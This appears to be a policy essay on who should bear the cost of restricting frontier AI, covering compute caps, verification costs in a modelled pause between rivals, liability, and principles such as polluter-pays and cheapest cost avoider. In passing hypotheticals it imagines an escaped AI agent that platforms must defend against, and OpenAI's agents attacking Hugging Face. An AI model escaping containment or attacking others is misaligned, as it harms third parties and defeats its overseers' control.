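Other proposals would limit AI development directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban training above a certain amount of compute worldwide. The larger cost would fall on developers that could no longer train bigger models and on their customers, regardless of who paid the inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI far more capable than people.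 It supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so those two governments would pay for much of the checking.

Some plans focus on sharing the benefits of AI. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, to which governments and companies could give money or computing time. Countries would not have to accept limits on AI to receive help. The "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Their shareholders would pay only if such profits arrived, so a country that gives up frontier training today could not count on the money.

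### What two rivals would pay for verification

Both rivals must gain more from an agreement than they give up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop capability research but continue safety research, and each must decide whether to cheat.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. That is longer than its six-month lag because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so the follower could catch up in 8.6 months after a year of compliance, and in 5.7 months after two years. The leader then has less time to discover cheating and respond, so the countries need more intensive monitoring.

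Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating but cheap enough for both countries to accept:

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) / η

- C is the value of cooperation to a country, R the value of an open race, and T the value of cheating successfully.
- w is the number of months in which the other country can still respond to cheating.
- m is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the expected number of discoveries per month if a country cheats.
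- η is what each country pays for one unit of that intensity.

In Gan's example, C is 2.5, R is 1.0, T is 3.2 and η is 27. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperation than from a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At the start, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country 0.86, or 57 percent of that gain. The cost rises to 97 percent of the gain by month 18 and exceeds it after month 18.9. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to last much longer, at five years.

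The values are illustrative, and the date depends heavily on them. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement can never begin. The standard of deterrence is also low, because in the example a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. A government that wanted to be 90 percent sure of catching cheating would have to pay about 5.2 at the start, more than three times its gain.

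Each country in the model pays for monitoring in advance, and neither pays the other. The country that gains less can therefore hold up the agreement. If the leader would end up with 55 percent of control after a race instead of 50 percent, the follower gains less from a pause and more from cheating. The last workable date for the agreement then moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

A payment from the leader could make up some of that difference. Gan's formulas imply that paying the follower 0.1, about 7 percent of what it gains from cooperating, would move the last date from month 10.8 to about month 16. The leader would have to withhold the payment until the follower had complied, since money paid in advance would not discourage cheating. The follower would then have to trust the leader to pay, as North Korea had to trust the United States and its allies to finish the reactors.

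The two countries could also extend the agreement without a payment. If both do the same amount of safety research during the pause and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable. In the example with equal stakes, this moves the last date from month 18.9 to 25.5.

### Uranium and compute

Uranium is cheap compared with the electricity it helps produce. Fuel makes up about a sixth of the running costs of existing American nuclear plants, and raw uranium is roughly half of that. The share is even smaller when construction costs are included. By contrast, compute is the largest expense for many AI developers. By outside estimates, OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its roughly $9 billion in total costs on compute in 2024.

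A compute bank would cost far more than the IAEA's fuel bank. At $2 an hour, the fuel bank's $150 million would rent 75 million hours on H100 chips, just enough for one training run of 10^26 operations. Lending a country 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $1.75 billion at that price, more than three times the IAEA's regular budget.

Paying for inspections is much less of a problem. The IAEA's verification budget is about 6 cents per megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity generated worldwide. An AI agency with the same budget, about $200 million a year, would cost 0.04 percent of Nvidia's annual sales at their late-2026 rate. Even if the agency needed ten times as much because software is harder to inspect than uranium, the cost would be small for the industry.

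Private ownership makes it harder for a government to promise compute to another country. Governments built much of the early nuclear industry, and the United States did not privatise its uranium enrichment company until 1998. Private companies already hold most of the world's AI compute, so a government would have to buy what it promised or order companies to provide it. If it bought the compute, taxpayers would pay and the extra demand could raise prices for other users. If it ordered companies to provide the compute, they would pay first, unless a court required the government to compensate them, and they might recover part of the cost from customers.

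As a reward for restraint, compute has one advantage over reactors, which is that the donor can withdraw it easily. KEDO could not take its half-built plant back from North Korea, but a data centre operator can end a customer's remote access within minutes and keep the chips. The donor can therefore provide access in stages and stop if the other country cheats. But the recipient may fear losing access for political reasons and want its own chips, just as countries that fear losing their fuel supply may want their own enrichment plants.

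The nuclear treaty mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, while a cap on frontier training would mainly restrict the United States and China. Most other countries have no frontier training to give up, but they can help enforce a cap at their own expense, for example by refusing to host secret data centres or by requiring permits for chip exports, as Malaysia does.

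## Principles for deciding who should pay

Governments shared the cost of nuclear restrictions according to what each would accept, which may differ from what each ought to have paid. Economists and legal scholars have proposed principles for deciding what would be fair or efficient, and five of them bear directly on compute restrictions:

- The party that creates a risk pays for controlling it.
- The people a restriction protects pay for it.
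- Those who can best afford the cost pay.
- The cost falls on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply.
- The public pays for things that benefit everyone, such as national security.

Two hypothetical cases help to compare the principles. A chip maker loses $400 million of profit because it is no longer allowed to sell $1 billion of chips to China. A developer loses $300 million of profit because it has to postpone a training run, and it must also spend $100 million on protecting its model weights. Both companies lose $400 million, so if a principle treats them differently, it does so because of what they do, not how much they lose.

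### The party that creates the risk

The polluter-pays principle entered international policy through the OECD's *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972). Under this principle, polluters must pay for the measures against pollution that authorities order, such as filters in a factory. It leaves open who pays for the damage that remains. A later OECD paper describes broader versions of the principle that would charge polluters for the full environmental cost.

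The best argument for the principle is that it makes prices include the cost of preventing pollution. If a steel mill pays for its own filters, the price of steel rises to cover them, and some customers switch to cleaner materials. The principle therefore determines who pays first, and the mill can pass the cost on. The developer would likewise comply even if it recovered the whole $400 million from its customers.

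This reasoning goes back to the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, and The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026) applies it to frontier AI. Developers will keep much of the income, while other people could suffer from cyberattacks, lost jobs or biological weapons. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. This suggests that developers should pay for much of the work of controlling that risk.

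Anthropic has voluntarily accepted one such cost by delaying training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* puts the delay at at least six weeks and adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work.

A six-week delay would probably cost Anthropic less than it spends on computing in that time. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. That averages about $6 billion every six weeks, but the chips can still serve customers or run safety research during the delay.

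The principle fits the chip maker less well. The OECD text also covers products that pollute when customers use them, as cars do, and a chip that helps a hostile army design weapons is similar. But the same chip can run a shopping website, and the chip maker doesn't decide what its customers train or how carefully they test it. It bears more responsibility if it ignores signs that a buyer works for the army. A charge that rose with the danger each buyer posed would follow the principle more closely than a ban, because a ban's cost to the seller depends on how much profit it made in China.

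### Paying for harm after it happens

Developers could also pay for any harm their models cause, which would give them a reason to prevent it. An essay in Noema argues for this because current law generally makes developers liable only if they skip well-established precautions and the victim can prove that those precautions would have prevented the harm.

Amodei would keep fault as the test for who pays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that AI companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI laws should not protect them from lawsuits. Under this test, if a careful developer's model still causes a disaster, the victims bear the loss.

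Even strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, gives too little incentive when a disaster would cost more than the company can pay. Suppose a developer spends x on safety, which leaves a probability p(x) of a disaster that causes harm h. The best choice for society minimises

x + p(x) × h

But shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, W. If W is smaller than h, the choice that suits them minimises

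x + p(x) × W

Lawfare cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. If h and W have these values, a precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $16 billion to society but only $2 billion to shareholders. A company that spent $5 billion on the precaution would lose money, even though it would be well worth taking for society.

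The proposal in Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for damage beyond what one of them could pay, which would give them a reason to watch each other. But five companies worth $2 trillion each could pay only $10 trillion of the $16 trillion, and their shares would probably be worth far less after such a disaster.

Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability alone inadequate and in some ways perverse. Society relies on developers to discover the risks, but a company may investigate less thoroughly if its findings could help someone sue it. Common Dreams objects more simply that nobody can pay compensation after an existential catastrophe. It calls for licensing and independent evaluation as well as liability and financial backstops. These arguments support making developers pay for prevention, as the 1972 principle does, even if they must also pay for damage.

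### Coase and the harm in both directions

Coase (1960) argues in *The Problem of Social Cost* that protecting one side harms the other, so a decision has to compare the two losses instead of asking the usual question of how to restrain the party that does harm. He concludes that the task is "to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted at the opening of the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023).

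Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. A third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops a year. Suppose it would add $2 to the rancher's profit. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he won't keep the third steer. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give up the steer, and both gain. The rancher keeps two steers either way, and the law affects only which neighbour ends up richer.

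The same would be true of chips if everyone could bargain at no cost. Suppose the $1 billion of chip sales is worth $400 million to the chip maker but exposes Americans to $600 million of expected harm. If the company had a right to sell, Americans could pay it $500 million to stop. If it needed their consent, it could not afford to compensate them for the harm.

A bargain would require about 340 million people, each with less than $2 at stake, to agree on a payment. They would disagree about the danger, and each would have a reason to let the others pay. Coase recognised that the costs of bargaining can prevent a deal, and he thought regulation could do better where many people are involved, as with factory smoke. But he also warned that officials make mistakes and face political pressure, and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest.

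Paying companies not to do something can also lead more companies to seek payment. Coase noticed that a rancher might plan a larger herd to get a larger payment, but he regarded this as a manoeuvre before a deal, with no lasting effect. The problem could last longer in AI, because if governments paid developers to cancel dangerous training runs, other companies could announce runs they never meant to carry out.

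Coase's argument means that a government should count the $400 million of business the chip maker would lose when deciding whether to restrict sales. Otherwise, officials might ban that business to prevent $50 million of expected harm. The argument does not show that a restricted company deserves compensation.

### The cheapest way to reduce the risk

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked how to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, he also considered the benefit of spreading losses among many people and the expense of running the system, as Coleman (2005) explains in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*.

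*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) recommends putting the cost of accidents or pollution on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, it recommends putting the cost on whoever can most easily pay someone else to take precautions.

Under both rules, the developer should usually pay. If a developer can isolate a dangerous test for $1 million, while 1,000 online platforms would each have to spend $100,000 to defend themselves against an escaped agent, isolation is 100 times cheaper. The developer also knows more about the model, and it can hire a security company far more easily than millions of possible victims can negotiate with the developer.

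The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes a system of tradable permits for large training runs, in which developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. If one developer needed 80 permits and a riskier one needed 150, at an invented price of $1 million each, better safeguards would save the safer developer $70 million.

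The chip maker can also cheaply reduce some of the danger by checking its customers and adding location checks to its chips. But the government is better placed to find out whether a Chinese company secretly works for the army. Once a ban is in force, making the chip maker bear the lost profit adds little to safety, except by discouraging it from designing products for customers it may not be allowed to serve.

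Who pays for the ban affects how much it costs. The company's loss grows from $400 million to $1 billion if it has already made chips that suit no other buyer, and it could avoid the extra $600 million by waiting for a licence before starting production. If the treasury repaid such losses, the company would have less reason to wait. The government could also reduce the loss by announcing the ban earlier, although Chinese buyers would then have time to stockpile. Because the government pays nothing for the lost sales, it may give too little thought to timing.

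Coleman considers Calabresi's book weakest on justice and fairness. The book addresses what society should do about accidents in general, rather than whether one person owes another compensation for a particular harm. Calabresi's test puts the cost on the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and that party may have done nothing wrong. If Hugging Face could have stopped OpenAI's agents with one inexpensive fix, the test might put the cost on Hugging Face, the company they attacked.

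### The people protected and the wider public

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that people should pay for a public service according to how much they value it. This approach tests whether the service is worth having. If an export ban costs $400 million and the people it protects would not give up that much for it, the ban is probably not worth having.

People have a reason to understate what they would pay for protection, because a ban protects them whether they contribute or not. Paul Samuelson explained this problem in 1954 in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. A government can solve it with compulsory taxes, but then people no longer pay according to how much they value protection.

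Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that defence should be paid for by "the general contribution of the whole society", since everyone benefits. By this principle, American taxpayers would repay the chip maker the $400 million, a little over $1 per resident. Like the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Armstrong*, the principle appeals to the idea that a few people should not carry a burden for everyone.

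Calabresi and Melamed draw a comparison with military service, for which a society can either draft soldiers or pay volunteers. An export ban resembles a draft because the company serves a public purpose without pay. But the comparison overstates the company's burden, because a draftee gives up months of life while a chip maker keeps its factories, designs and other customers. Investors who bought the company's shares after October 2022 also knew that the rules could tighten and probably paid less for the shares as a result, so repaying these investors in full would give them a windfall.

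A slower, safer training run protects people everywhere, not only the American taxpayers who might be charged for it. Splitting a $400 million cost among 8 billion people would come to 5 cents each, but no government can tax them all. Many of them also use little AI, and it seems unfair to charge them for protection from a danger that others create for profit. American taxpayers have a stronger reason to fund defences against foreign spies than precautions against the developer's own mistakes, because defending against spies is part of ordinary national defence.

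### Those best able to pay

Smith also wrote that people should support the government in proportion to their abilities, by which he meant the income they enjoy under its protection. The usual modern argument for this is that losing $1,000 does less harm to a rich person than to a poor one.

Ability to pay is harder to apply to companies than to people. A large chip maker belongs partly to ordinary savers through their pension funds, while a small start-up may belong to a billionaire. An income tax can therefore target rich people more accurately than a charge on big companies. But a company's size still affects whether it can survive a loss. Nvidia could absorb its H20 losses, while the same percentage loss might bankrupt a small supplier that depended on one Chinese customer.

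Judged by ability to pay, the chip maker should bear its own $400 million loss if it is as large as Nvidia, but should get help if the loss threatens to put it out of business. A developer's ability to pay can be hard to judge. Anthropic, for example, may be worth about $2 trillion, but it has promised much of its future income to computing suppliers.

Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth as a separate reason for assigning costs, and warn that no single theory covers people's views about it. Assigning costs by wealth also does nothing to improve safety. If a rich, careful developer pays for the precautions of a poor, reckless one, the reckless developer has less reason to change.

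### Where the principles agree

| Principle | Chip maker that may not sell to China | Developer that must slow or secure its training |
|---|---|---|
| The risk creator pays | Mainly the user who misuses the chips, and the chip maker to a smaller degree | Developer, then its customers through higher prices |
| The people protected pay | People in the United States and allied countries | People everywhere |
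| Those best able pay | Large chip makers, with help for small suppliers | Large, rich developers |
| The cheapest party to reduce the risk pays | Chip maker for customer checks, government for intelligence | Developer for most precautions, government for intelligence |
| The public pays for public goods | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, most clearly for defence against foreign states |

The case for charging the developer is much stronger. The developer creates the risk and can usually reduce it most cheaply, and the largest developers can afford to pay. The main exception is protection against foreign intelligence services, where the government has knowledge and powers that no company can buy.

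The principles conflict more when applied to the chip maker. The US government cannot charge the Chinese user who would misuse the chips, though that user is the obvious party to pay. The 25 percent charge on chip sales reaches some Chinese buyers, but it treats harmless and dangerous ones alike. It is reasonable for taxpayers to help with losses that a company could neither foresee nor avoid, but they have much less reason to replace profits that a company expected from a market it knew might close.

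### What companies have proposed

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the leading AI companies fund a new standards body, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* quotes Hassabis as writing that the money would "likely mostly come from industry". Industry funding follows the polluter-pays principle, but Tech Trenches objects that it would give the companies influence over the regulator.

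Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a dangerous model. The comparison does not extend to funding. The FAA gets most of its money from taxes on air travel and fuel, so if an AI regulator were funded the same way, users would pay much of the cost.

OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to press reports cited in the Amuse on X newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The bill would make large developers pay for their own audits. Supporting some provisions is weak evidence that OpenAI agrees developers should bear this cost.

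Nvidia has lobbied for permission to sell to China, and it opposed the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, arguing that the rule would harm American competitiveness. It appears to want fewer restrictions more than compensation, but that too is an inference. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, also sided with President Trump against a slowdown in AI development. Amodei supports both export controls and slower development, so Anthropic would bear part of the cost of what it proposes. It could also gain from the controls if they leave more chips for American customers.

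### Rich incumbents and foreign competitors

Making developers pay may protect the richest of them from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford the rules Amodei wants. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That averages $200 million a year, which would be 4 percent of revenue for a competitor that earns $5 billion a year and 40 percent for one that earns $500 million.

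A government could reduce this problem by charging in proportion to revenue and exempting small developers. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants the rules to cover only frontier companies. But a new company must reach the frontier to challenge Anthropic, and it would then lose the exemption. A shared pool of evaluators, funded by a levy on revenue, would help more.

Waiting for a verifier could cost a new competitor more than fees do. Amuse on X accepts that the FRONTIER Act spares small developers, but worries that there will be too few qualified verifiers. A developer that spends $10 billion over three years spends about $280 million a month, so it would spend almost $1.7 billion if it had to wait six months for a verifier before releasing a model. Governments should therefore make sure there are enough verifiers before making verification compulsory.

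Developers might also move abroad. A country can limit this by applying the same duties to every company that sells there, wherever it trains its models. The OECD principles call for equal treatment of imported and domestic products. Moving is difficult while most AI compute is in the United States and American rules restrict where the chips can go. Applying duties to sellers works for commercial developers but not for a foreign army that trains models for its own use. Only an agreement with its government, or controls on its access to chips, could address that.

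### Subsidies for a risky industry

If taxpayers cover the cost of safety, AI looks cheaper than it is, and developers have less reason to avoid expensive risks. The OECD principles oppose subsidies that would significantly distort trade or investment. They allow exceptions to the polluter-pays principle, particularly during a transition, but only if the exceptions do not cause such distortions.

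Supporters of public funding usually want it to pay for safety work rather than repay losses. Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, proposes tax credits for safety research and penalties for companies that break the rules. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that tax credits and government purchasing can succeed politically where mandates fail, because they impose no compliance costs on companies.

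Tax credits for safety research can pay for a lot of work that companies would have done anyway. Suppose developers spend $1 billion a year on safety research, and a 25 percent credit raises this to $1.1 billion. Taxpayers pay $275 million for $100 million of additional research. A credit only for spending above last year's level would cost $25 million in the first year, but it would reward companies that had previously spent little. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that AI taxes should do more than correct for harm, so a government could also tax the industry and use the money for safety.

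Government-funded testing is easier to defend than a subsidy, because the results help the government and the wider public. Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, roughly £1 per resident, while its American counterpart gets $10 million. Taxpayers fund the British institute, so its testers have no commercial interest in passing a model. A government could still recover the cost from developers through a tax that goes into the general budget, which would keep the testers' pay independent of the companies they test.

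### Users who gain little

Developers often pass charges on to users, and a flat price rise can be hardest on the users who gain least from the service. Suppose a monthly subscription rises from $20 to $22. A lawyer who saves $500 of work a month by using the service pays the extra $2 and hardly notices. A student who values the service at $21 a month cancels. The student gives up a net benefit of $1, which is less than the lawyer's extra $2, but no longer has access to the service.

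Charging users has one advantage, which is that heavy users of AI pay more than people who use none. But a subscriber who asks for recipes adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, so a higher price mainly discourages harmless use. Charging for the training of dangerous models would match the charge to the risk more accurately, but subscribers might then wait longer for a better model instead of paying a higher bill.

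A government could protect such users by requiring a cheap basic service or by giving schools and libraries computing credits. Other customers, shareholders or taxpayers would have to pay for either. People who never use AI would still share the risk if the government did not restrict training compute, and many of them live in countries that neither tax the developers nor have a say in how the developers train their models.
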